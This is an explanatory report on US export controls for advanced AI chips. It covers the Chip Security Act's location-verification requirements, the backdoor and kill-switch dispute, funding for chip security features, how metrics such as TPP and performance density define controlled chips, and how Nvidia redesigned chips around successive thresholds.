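### Whether the requirements are feasible

Trade groups objected to the bill's tracking requirements soon after its introduction. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, asked the House committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" rules. According to Transformer, they wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The semiconductor association was still objecting in March 2026.

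This objection is weak when applied to the whole bill, because inspections and inventories already exist. It applies mainly to pings, which Newsroom America describes as the toughest of the options. Even for pings, Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible when the act became law.

Supporters say the basic technology is already available. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the prototype on Nvidia's H100, which a small team of "generalist software engineers" built in a few weeks from readily available software. Nvidia has since begun offering its own location software and requires some overseas cloud companies to use it, so it will have trouble arguing that Congress is asking for something impossible.

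Other chip designers may have a better case against the act, which would apply to them too. Not every controlled chip has the signing function that secure pings need. Commerce could let companies whose chips lack it use audits instead, but frequent audits of many small sites would be expensive. A smaller designer with few staff abroad might find the rule much harder to follow than Nvidia would.

The trade groups also said that location verification had to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it. That is a fair reply to a demand for complete proof in advance, but a system that works for a few cooperative data centers could still produce thousands of false alarms, or miss well-prepared smugglers, when hundreds of companies have to use it.

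The June amendment gives the trade groups part of what they asked for. Commerce would have to study feasibility and cost before writing the rule, but Congress would already have ordered it to write one. Since requirements may vary by region, Commerce could start with pings in a few places with known smuggling routes, such as Malaysia and Singapore, and use audits elsewhere until it had results. That would test the system against real smugglers without making every data center abroad depend on it at the start.

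### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that gets around its normal protections. Nvidia is worried about both security and sales. It fears that foreign customers won't trust chips with government-mandated tracking, even if the tracking gives no one control over them. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees technical backdoors and tracking in general as the same problem of lost trust. Chinese regulators gave the company reason to worry in July 2025, when they summoned it over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

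The bill's early history helps explain why people connect it with kill switches. Shortly before the House bill appeared, Rep. Bill Foster, who later cosponsored it, told Reuters about a plan to direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. Cotton's bill required only location verification at first, but it also directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and Commerce would have had to require any it judged appropriate.

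That study had gone by June 2026. Instead, the June amendment provides that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require:

- a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area
- a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity
- a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware

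CSIS describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker. Under it, the act doesn't oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring one. Another clause preserves all of the department's other powers under export law. To give foreign customers a guarantee, Congress would have to write that Commerce "may not" require a mechanism that disables a chip.

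The word "meaningfully" was also added after July 2025, when the draft referred to mechanisms that "undermine" cybersecurity. The change is understandable, because almost any new software adds some risk, and a strict reading of the earlier wording might have ruled out all of it. But the new wording leaves Commerce to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Calling the pings themselves a backdoor is misleading. They show roughly how far a chip could be from the landmark, but they don't give the landmark access to the customer's model or data or the power to stop the chip. The method would usually need a firmware or software update from the chip's designer, but Nvidia can already issue updates for its chips, so Congress would be adding a use for existing access.

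Security risks remain. A mistake in the signing code could expose a key, and a careless design could let attackers send the chip something other than a harmless challenge. The Commerce Department's record of chips might be an even more attractive target than the chips themselves, especially for foreign intelligence services, because it could list the location and current user of almost every advanced American AI chip abroad. Protecting that database better would help customers more than another promise about kill switches.

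Opening the software to outside researchers, as Nvidia plans to do with its own tool, would address some of the technical fears, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to Americans knowing anything about its computers. For such customers, Commerce could accept audits instead of pings, or eventually use the competitiveness waiver, but either would weaken checks in those countries.

### Slow deadlines and predictable inspections

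Rehman makes the opposite complaint, that the bill moves too slowly and requires too little of inspectors. Rehman acknowledges having no legal experience and not having researched the bill deeply, but the essay's two main points are reasonable and follow from the wording of the committee's text.

Moving the deadline from 180 days to a year gave Commerce an extra 185 days. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, about 140,000 chips would be smuggled in that time. The earlier deadline would have prevented far fewer than that, because no mechanism would catch every smuggler and the new rule would mainly affect later exports.

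Rehman suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association produced the longer deadlines. The timing fits, because the association's letter and the draft with the one-year deadline both date from July 2025, but that doesn't prove the association caused the change. There were also practical reasons for the extra time, since an agency with only 180 days to write rules might have copied whatever Nvidia already offered, with little chance to test it or hear from other companies.

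The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster, and Rehman urges the public to press for that. An early rule would be easiest for methods that need no new technology, such as inspections of high-risk sites. The longer wait for enhancements is harder to defend, because four years could pass between the act and the first stronger requirements, long enough for smugglers to learn how to beat the original ones. An earlier first review, perhaps six months after the final rule, would at least show whether smugglers were doing so.

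Rehman also objects that the definition requires audits to be periodic but not random or unannounced, so a dishonest operator might have time to prepare. Rehman contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where surprise is an established part of the method.

Commerce could fix the problem without going back to Congress. Random visits can still be periodic, so Commerce could require a certain number each year and keep the dates secret. Exporters could make access at short notice a condition of sale, and Commerce could refuse to accept audits as the mechanism for any customer who didn't agree.

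## Who pays for chip security features

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act has no rule on who should pay for firmware updates, landmark servers and surprise inspections. Philanthropists and public agencies now fund some of the research, and Nvidia pays to put location features in its own products. Nvidia, data center operators and BIS share the cost of running checks. The act would probably leave most of the new costs with companies that sell chips abroad, and they could pass some on to customers.

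### Research, products and checks

Research costs depend on the feature. A small team built the ping prototype for the H100 in a few weeks, but a tamper-responding enclosure for a rack of GPUs would need years of work and a laboratory that can attack it.

Turning a prototype into a product is mostly the chip designer's job, whoever funded the research, because Nvidia GPUs only run firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia paid to develop Fleet Intelligence and offers it for free. Customers also use it to monitor their GPUs, so they have a reason to install it unrelated to smuggling.

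Software features probably cost little per chip. IAPS estimates that a ping system would cost less than $1 million, or less than $10 per GPU if spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers. Even at $10 million, the cost would be $100 per GPU, or 0.4 percent of the price of a $25,000 chip. These figures exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

Inspections cost more per chip for small customers. A hypothetical $10,000 visit would add $1 per chip at a site with 10,000 GPUs and $625 per chip at a site with 16. The June amendment doesn't specify who would pay. It attaches the requirement to the chip, not to a particular company, and Commerce would have to ask the public to help clarify which people and companies the rules cover.

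### The official cost estimate

The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the House committee approved in March would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each per year. Congress would have to appropriate it separately, so BIS might have to do the extra work without the extra staff.

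The ten employees would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO doesn't list landmark servers or visits to foreign data centers among their tasks. If Commerce decided to run the servers or conduct the visits itself, it would need a larger budget. Fines wouldn't cover that expense, since CBO expects very few additional penalties and estimates a net budget gain of under $500,000 over about ten years.

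CBO found that the Chip Security Act's mandates would cost companies less than the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act threshold, which is $214 million for 2026. That estimate covers only companies that don't need a license and would have to give Commerce information about chips they make, sell or transfer. It excludes what license holders would spend on pings, audits and firmware, because nobody is entitled to an export license and so the conditions for getting one don't count as mandates. Those costs could exceed $214 million without contradicting CBO's finding.

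### Public research money

The CHIPS Research and Development Office, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, funds work on American chip technology. Under NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), American companies, universities and nonprofits can apply until September 2029. The office expects projects to last five years and wants budgets of at least $10 million.

Two of the topics are relevant to chip security: measurement methods for security and supply chain verification, and standards for security and provenance (the record of where a part came from). Both cover chips in general. Location verification isn't listed, but the lists aren't exhaustive, so an applicant could still propose it. However, a ping system that costs $1 million would fall below the minimum budget, while a tamper-resistant enclosure might cost about the right amount.

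An amendment in April 2026 lets the office invest in companies as well as fund particular projects. Recipients may have to give the Commerce Department shares, royalties or licenses to their inventions. This could get taxpayers some of their money back, but if Commerce owned part of a company that sold location checks, it would profit from any rule it wrote requiring them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded chip security for years. Its Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon program aimed to create design software that adds protections to a chip automatically, so that engineers with little security expertise could weigh protection against cost and speed. In 2020 DARPA chose teams led by Synopsys, which makes chip design software, and the defense company Northrop Grumman. The program covered chips in general, but such tools could help a small AI chip designer.

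The newer program is harder to assess. In its overview, DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) invites proposals on "cyber security, artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI hardware". The only technical area it names is "cyber security performance in AI", which could mean protecting AI systems or measuring how good they are at hacking. This wording doesn't show whether the hardware work concerns the security of AI chips, and the technical details are in a top secret addendum.

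DARPA planned to make several awards for 36 months of research under Bordeaux, and only American organizations could apply. Even if the research improves chip security, the results may stay classified. Commerce could hardly base a public rule on classified results, and a foreign data center could not judge whether the resulting features were safe to install.

Britain's Digital Security by Design program put about £70 million of public money into processors that block common memory errors, and the chip designer Arm built a prototype. This work was also on general chip security. It could make the software around a location check harder to attack, but it doesn't help find a missing GPU.

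### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to explore using new and existing location features to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. The plan could not appropriate money, and the recommendation didn't require anyone to build or buy anything.

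The clearest results so far are Nvidia's location software, which the company confirmed five months after the plan, and the Chip Security Act. The Commerce Department's research office amended its funding call nine months after the plan but did not add location verification to the topics. The call was an obvious way for the department to ask outside engineers to explore the idea, though other parts of the government may be working on it.

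### Longview's funding round

Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, its term for chip features that can verify or enforce rules about a chip's use. It wanted designs that engineers could implement within one to five years, preferably through firmware updates or additions to existing chips. Individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply.

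For location verification, Longview wanted a full working system for leading Nvidia chips, accurate to about 100 to 500 km. An early prototype existed, but it relied on the server's CPU, so someone could move the GPUs and leave the CPU behind to answer pings. Longview suggested having the Nvidia hardware sign replies directly, or encrypting the connection between the GPU and the landmark. It also wanted applicants to measure how well the system resisted stolen keys and deliberate delays.

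The round also covered offline licensing, sensors that estimate what a chip is doing, and limits on how fast anyone could copy an AI model out of a data center. Other grants were to pay for secure enclosures, attacks on existing features such as secure boot, and workshops. Longview was especially interested in flaws that no update can fix, because designers have to remove those in the next generation of chips.

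Longview aimed the work at organizations that would cheat if they expected to get away with it, since better tamper protection could deter them. Many customers of chip smugglers probably belong in this group, although a buyer inside China has little to fear from American inspectors. Longview thinks ordinary companies don't need such close checking and that a hostile government willing to cheat openly will probably defeat the hardware.

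The budget was small for so many goals. Longview was also considering a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for a new research organization that would build working FlexHEG devices within two to three years. At the upper end, that grant alone would have used up the whole round. The CHIPS research office's minimum for a single project is as large as the maximum for the round.

### Incentives in the Chip Security Act

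Congress can also reward chipmakers without giving them money. The May 2025 bill relied mainly on requirements, though its opening findings suggested that better security could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Editing marks in the July 2025 draft show that "incentives" replaced "requirements" in the clause on stronger mechanisms. Huizenga's next draft, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept that change and made faster licensing a definite part of the incentives. The June 2026 amendment dropped the reference to faster licensing but added support for research.

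| Version | Faster licensing | Wider permitted destinations | Research support |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Only suggested in the findings | Commerce may recommend them for chips with stronger mechanisms | None |
| July 2025 | A possible incentive for stronger mechanisms | As in May | None |
| August 2025 | Commerce must develop it for any improvement it identifies | As in May | None |
| June 2026 | Not mentioned | Commerce may recommend them for chips with basic or stronger mechanisms | Commerce must support it "where necessary" |

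Faster licensing could be worth more to a company than the feature costs. Suppose a license for an order of 10,000 GPUs at $25,000 each takes 60 days. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, financing the $250 million order for that long costs about $2.1 million, or $205 per chip. That is at least twice the rough cost of a software location check. But faster licensing is no incentive for sales that don't need a license, and BIS would need enough staff to speed up some applications without slowing down the rest.

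Permission to sell in more countries could be worth much more, because it could open a market that is now closed or restricted. But a company can't count on getting it, because the Commerce Department would only have to include any recommendations it had in its reports to Congress, and no company would gain a right to sell anywhere new. Relaxing the rules in return for a ping system would also create a security risk in a country with many smugglers, who might learn to beat the system.

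The research clause is similarly vague. Most of its examples concern documentation and standards, such as updated threat models (descriptions of likely attackers and their methods) and ways to trace parts and data. Commerce could support other work, but the amendment sets aside no money for any of it. The clause is part of the assessment of enhancements, so the research might not start until two years after the act became law.

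Incentives matter most for features that go beyond the minimum. A company would need the basic mechanism to export at all, so it would need little further reward for adding one, but Commerce could decide never to require stronger tamper resistance. The amendment directs Commerce to develop incentives for both features, which could still include faster licensing. The negotiators may have changed these provisions in the December 2026 bill.

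### Public money or the vendor's

Economists would expect companies to underinvest in a security feature that mostly benefits someone other than the customer, and this is the case for public funding. A cloud company in Singapore, for example, gains little from proving to the US government that its GPUs aren't in China. If Nvidia added an expensive enclosure for that purpose, the customer would be paying for American export enforcement and might prefer a rival's chip without one.

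This argument is weaker for features that customers already want. Longview points out that AI companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that a thief could copy as files, and that some of these companies are hiring hardware security specialists. Secure boot and protected keys help both these companies and BIS. A location check can use the same protections, so customers have already paid for much of what it needs.

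Vendors profit from the exports that create the risk of diversion, sometimes including sales to smugglers' front companies. It seems reasonable to ask them to cover security features that cost $10 to $100 on a $25,000 chip. Nvidia has paid for restrictions before when they suited its business, such as when it limited how well some of its GPUs could mine cryptocurrency to keep more of them available for gamers. A grant for basic location software would now mostly pay Nvidia for something it has already built.

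Smaller designers have a better claim to financial help. If the engineering costs $5 million (another invented figure), a company that sells a million chips pays $5 per chip, while one that sells 5,000 pays $1,000. Publicly funded open-source code that any designer could adapt would reduce this difference, and outsiders could check it for mistakes.

On balance, vendors should pay for software features and routine checks on their own chips. Public money would be more useful for independent attempts to break those features, because a company has little reason to fund research that might embarrass it. Public money could also support enclosures and other hardware that no customer is asking for yet.

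It is harder to decide who should pay for landmark servers and auditors. If Nvidia pays the server operators and auditors directly, they may be reluctant to report its customers. A fee on each exported chip could solve this if Commerce collected the money and chose the auditors itself. If 500,000 chips were exported each year, a $10 fee would raise $5 million a year, about twice what CBO expects the ten new BIS employees to cost. The June amendment doesn't create such a fee.

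## The measurable properties that bring a chip under control

A company has to work out whether the rules cover its chip before it considers licenses or location checks. BIS can't expect every exporter to judge whether a processor is important for AI, so it uses numbers that designers publish on data sheets or that manufacturers already have. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Other measures describe the chip's silicon area, its memory and its links to other chips.

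### Total processing performance

AI models spend most of their computing time on multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The official formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

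MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Data sheets usually include this doubling, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input, to get the TPP. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of 3A090, whatever its size.

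The counting rules are:

- If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.
- If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts.
- Sparsity doesn't count. This is a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and chipmakers often advertise the higher speed it allows.
- The TPPs of all the processing units on a chip add up, so a package with two processor dies gets the total for both.
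- The speed is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, even if no customer ever reaches it.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast at 8 bits, so the TPP is the same. At 64 bits, which scientists use for simulations, it performs about 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. If BIS had counted only 64-bit arithmetic, the H100 would have been below the 4,800 threshold. An exporter who used Nvidia's advertised speed with sparsity would wrongly double the TPP to 31,664.

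The H100 does not support 4-bit arithmetic, but Blackwell chips do. The table uses Nvidia's highest published speeds without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 1,979 | None | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

On the B200, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so 4-bit arithmetic makes no difference to its TPP. Nvidia then made the B300's 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, which raised the TPP by half. A company that trains models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets no extra arithmetic speed from this change, but a company that runs finished models at 4 bits might.

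Even the B200 has more than one defensible TPP score. It runs about 10 percent slower in ordinary eight-GPU servers than in Nvidia's largest racks, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000 in those servers. Both scores are far above 4,800, so the difference doesn't affect the B200's classification, but it would matter for a chip close to a limit.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat and are standard in advanced chips. It excludes memory dies and logic dies made with older, flat transistors.

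The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. The B200's two dies have a combined area of roughly 1,600 mm², for a density of about 25. The B200's TPP is two and a half times the H100's, but its density is only about 30 percent higher because it uses twice as much silicon.

The density test makes it harder to avoid the rules by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The strictest part of 3A090 also covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four would need licenses wherever the H100 did.

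Splitting the H100 into ten separately packaged chips would avoid the controls, because each chip would have a total processing performance (TPP) of only 1,583. The buyer would then need ten packages to match one H100, and data would have to travel between them over slower links. If the designer put the ten chips back into one package, their TPPs would be added together again.

A designer could also lower the density by using more silicon. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 has a density of 7.5 on a 400 mm² die and 5 on a 600 mm² die. The larger version would avoid the strictest category but still fall into a second one, 3A090.b, which starts at a density of 1.6 for that TPP. To get below 1.6, the chip would need more than 1,875 mm² of advanced silicon, over twice as much as an H100, and few customers would want to pay for that.

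### Memory, links and transistor count

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines two more measures. It allows case-by-case review of some exports to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

DRAM is the working memory that holds a model while the chip runs it. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data can move between the processor and all its DRAM, whether the memory is in the processor's package or beside it on the circuit board.

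Interconnect bandwidth is the combined data rate, in both directions, of all the chip's external connections, including its connection to the server's CPU. An H100 has 900 GB/s of fast links to other GPUs and 128 GB/s through the standard slot that connects it to the CPU, totaling 1,028 GB/s. Links between dies in the same package don't count. If a chip reaches some of its memory over an external link, the designer must count that link's bandwidth as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so moving memory to another box doesn't exclude it.

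Exporters also have to report "copackaged DRAM capacity," which the rule doesn't define. It presumably means the number of gigabytes of memory inside the package, which is 80 for a standard H100. The policy sets no limit on memory capacity or interconnect bandwidth. BIS's original 2022 controls included an interconnect test, but BIS dropped it when it simplified the category in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

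Transistor count is for foundries, which may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. BIS found that customers might misstate a chip's performance, that contracts could bar a foundry from studying the design file, and that even the file might not make the performance clear. But a foundry always knows its own manufacturing process and can measure the die:

Approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

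BIS uses an estimated transistor count to decide when a foundry must presume that an unfamiliar customer's chip is controlled. The formula multiplies the die's area by the maximum transistor density of the process. For a package with several advanced logic dies, their counts are added together. The result can be much too high, because designers rarely pack transistors that tightly. If a process could fit 130 million per mm² (an invented figure), the formula would give an H100-sized die about 106 billion transistors, though the real H100 has 80 billion. In close cases, the foundry can make a better estimate from the design file.

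### What each property predicts

Arithmetic speed matters most for training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could finish in a little over seven days. Chips with twice the TPP could do it in half the time if their memory and links were fast enough.

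Engineers often estimate whether memory will keep up with the roofline model:

Attainable speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip needs to perform about 295 operations on each byte to use its full processing speed. Training can often reach that level because it reuses the same data many times. But when generating text for one user, the chip has to read nearly the whole model from memory for every token and does only about one operation per byte.

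A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers fills 60 GB. An H100 can read the whole model about 56 times a second, which limits it to about 56 tokens a second for one user, although its arithmetic units could handle more than 16,000. An H200 has the same TPP but faster memory, so its limit is 80 tokens a second. Cloud companies use the arithmetic units better by answering many users at once, but memory bandwidth remains a common bottleneck.

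The table compares five Nvidia chips, including the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) also lists the B200's memory bandwidth and uses the chip as a benchmark for a new processor design.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 24 |
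| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 96 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 141 |
| B200 | 40,000 | About 25 | 8,000 | Up to 192 |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, so in the example above it could generate up to 67 tokens a second, compared with the H100's 56. The H20 is much weaker for training, but a regulator who looked only at TPP would wrongly conclude that it was also much weaker for this kind of text generation.

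Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. A 70-billion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two H100s. Stored as 4-bit numbers, it takes up 35 GB and fits on one.

Interconnect bandwidth matters more as a cluster grows. In one common training method, the chips work on different pieces of text and then combine their corrections to the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, those corrections can amount to 140 GB. Sending them takes about 0.3 seconds over an H100's fast links, at 450 GB/s in each direction, and 2.8 seconds over a typical 50 GB/s network connection. Engineers can avoid part of this delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating.

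*MCHA* (2026) offers some support for measuring both kinds of bandwidth. It modeled changes to five parts of a chip design built around memory, and found that main memory bandwidth and the links between chips had the largest effect on overall speed. The design is unusual, though, so the result may not carry over to Nvidia's GPUs.

### The separate control on high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies placed next to the processor. Almost all advanced AI chips for data centers use it. Until December 2024, 3A090 covered processors but not separate HBM stacks, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could still import the memory and package it with its own processor.

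BIS closed this gap in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It reasoned that a fast processor can't reach its full capability without fast memory, and that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. The new entry, 3A090.c, uses this measure:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s / area of the stack or package in mm²

The control applies above 2 GB/s per mm², a level that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded. Ordinary memory is far below it. A typical GDDR6 chip, the kind on many gaming cards, moves 64 GB/s through a 168 mm² package, or about 0.4 GB/s per mm².

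BIS chose density because a limit on total bandwidth would have been easy to avoid. Suppose the limit were 500 GB/s per stack. A manufacturer could replace one 800 GB/s stack with two half-size stacks of 400 GB/s each, and neither would need a license. Their bandwidth density would be the same as the original stack's.

The change applies to HBM shipped on its own, although *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes it as an additional constraint on exportable chips. Once HBM is in a package whose main function is processing, whether the package needs a license depends on the processor's TPP and performance density. BIS still treats a stack attached to a simple control die as memory, so the change applies to that too.

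A license exception allows some exports of HBM with a density below 3.3. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging plant. When the plant has to send the finished chips back, the exporter counts the stacks inside them. If it sent 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are missing, it has to resolve the discrepancy before continuing or, if it can't, report it to BIS within 60 days.

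### Peak and delivered performance

TPP measures what a chip could do if its arithmetic units were never idle. Meta reported that its H100s delivered about 380 to 430 trillion operations per second while training Llama 3, or 38 to 43 percent of their peak. At 40 percent of peak, the seven-day training run described above would take more than 18 days.

The gap matters because the share of performance a chip loses depends heavily on its design. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites work by Davies and Sankaralingam, who found that chip designs specialized for AI on an older 12-nanometer process could beat general-purpose designs on a newer 7-nanometer process by 2.2 times in training and 2.5 times in running models. By contrast, moving from 12 to 3 nanometers improved performance on transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, by at most 2.9 times.

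These findings are a particular problem for limits on performance density. An older process needs more area for the same circuits, which lowers a chip's performance density even if a clever design makes it very good at AI. A country without access to the newest factories has a strong incentive to design such chips.

BIS still has a good reason to use peak figures, which are easier to calculate and harder to dispute than delivered performance. Delivered performance depends on the model, the software and the skill of the customer's engineers, so the same GPU could pass a test in one laboratory and fail it in another. A manufacturer could also submit a chip with deliberately poor software and release a better version after the sale.

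For case-by-case exports to China, BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the exporter's figures for TPP, both kinds of bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the sale. This protects against a false data sheet, but an accurate one can still give a poor idea of how useful the chip is for AI.

### Many weaker chips

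A limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many chips a customer can buy. About seven H20s have the same combined TPP as one H100. The buyer pays for more servers and electricity, and the chips lose time exchanging data, but a company that can't get H100s may accept these drawbacks.

In January 2026, BIS began to count chips together, limiting the total TPP of each chip model exported to China to half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* put the limit at up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, or about two years of Chinese chip production. The limit rises with American sales, so it prevents China from getting most of the supply but sets no fixed ceiling on its computing power.

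The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, applies the same idea to data centers. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s, 300 B200s or 5,070 H20s. Weaker chips can now trigger the requirement if there are enough of them, provided they are advanced enough to fall under 3A090.

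Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would struggle to use all 7,000 GPUs for a single training run. They would be much better suited to answering users' questions, since each site could run its own copy of the model.

### Gaming cards and better measures

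Graphics and AI both need a lot of parallel arithmetic, so TPP can't separate gaming cards from AI chips. The RTX 4090 has more than twice the H20's TPP. But the H20 has features that are useful for large language models: four times the memory and memory bandwidth of the RTX 4090, and fast links to other GPUs, which the RTX 4090 lacks.

BIS deals with the overlap partly by considering a chip's intended use. If a chip isn't designed or marketed for data centers, 3A090 covers it only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and even then a license exception may be available. This spares most gamers and their suppliers, but marketing isn't a physical property, and buyers can still put gaming cards in data centers.

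Memory bandwidth would separate the two groups better. IAPS says higher DRAM bandwidth lets companies train larger models, use chips more efficiently and run memory-intensive designs such as mixture-of-experts models. The January 2026 policy therefore tests bandwidth as well as TPP. The H200 passes both tests and the B200 fails both.

But this bandwidth test affects only how BIS reviews a license application, not whether 3A090 covers a processor. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 and the B200's memory bandwidth would fall outside 3A090, even though it could generate text for a single user about as fast as a B200.

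BIS could fix this by covering any data center processor that exceeds either a TPP limit or a bandwidth limit. The H20 would exceed a bandwidth limit of 3,000 GB/s, for example, while the RTX 4090 would fall far below it. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, different memory restrictions slowed different stages of a chatbot's work, which also suggests that memory should have its own limit. The evidence doesn't yet show where to set that limit, and a low one would affect chips for weather forecasting and other scientific work that depends on fast memory.

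## How export thresholds and chip designs changed in response to each other

Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the American limits on sales to China. BIS twice responded by restricting the new designs, but it took a year or more each time, while Nvidia usually needed only a few months. In its January 2026 rule, BIS reversed the pattern by setting limits just above two existing chips and letting exporters apply to sell them in China.

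### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

BIS announced its first thresholds for AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing score, an early form of TPP, was at least 4,800.
- Its connections to other chips, not counting memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total.

Nvidia's A100, its main data center GPU before the H100, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links to other GPUs carry 600 GB/s.

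Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either a chip's arithmetic speed or its link speed. Slower arithmetic would have hurt almost every AI task, so Nvidia slowed the links. By November 2022 it was offering the A800, a version of the A100 whose fast links carried 400 GB/s. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in spring 2023. The link speeds below include the bandwidth of the slot that connects each chip to the CPU.

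| Chip | Processing score | Total link speed (GB/s) | License needed for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | No |

Nvidia could move this quickly partly because the government had already restricted the A100 and H100 by letter in late August.

The slower links hindered training, but not severely. Sending 140 GB of model updates takes about 0.7 seconds over an H800's links, compared with 0.3 seconds over an H100's. These links mostly connect GPUs in the same server, though, and traffic between servers goes through network cards, which Nvidia didn't have to slow down.

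The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15 percent) to communication, though they would probably have needed to assign some on H100s too. V3 was still competitive with leading American models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. BIS announced revised export thresholds two months later.

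### The 2023 rule, the H20 and the RTX 4090D

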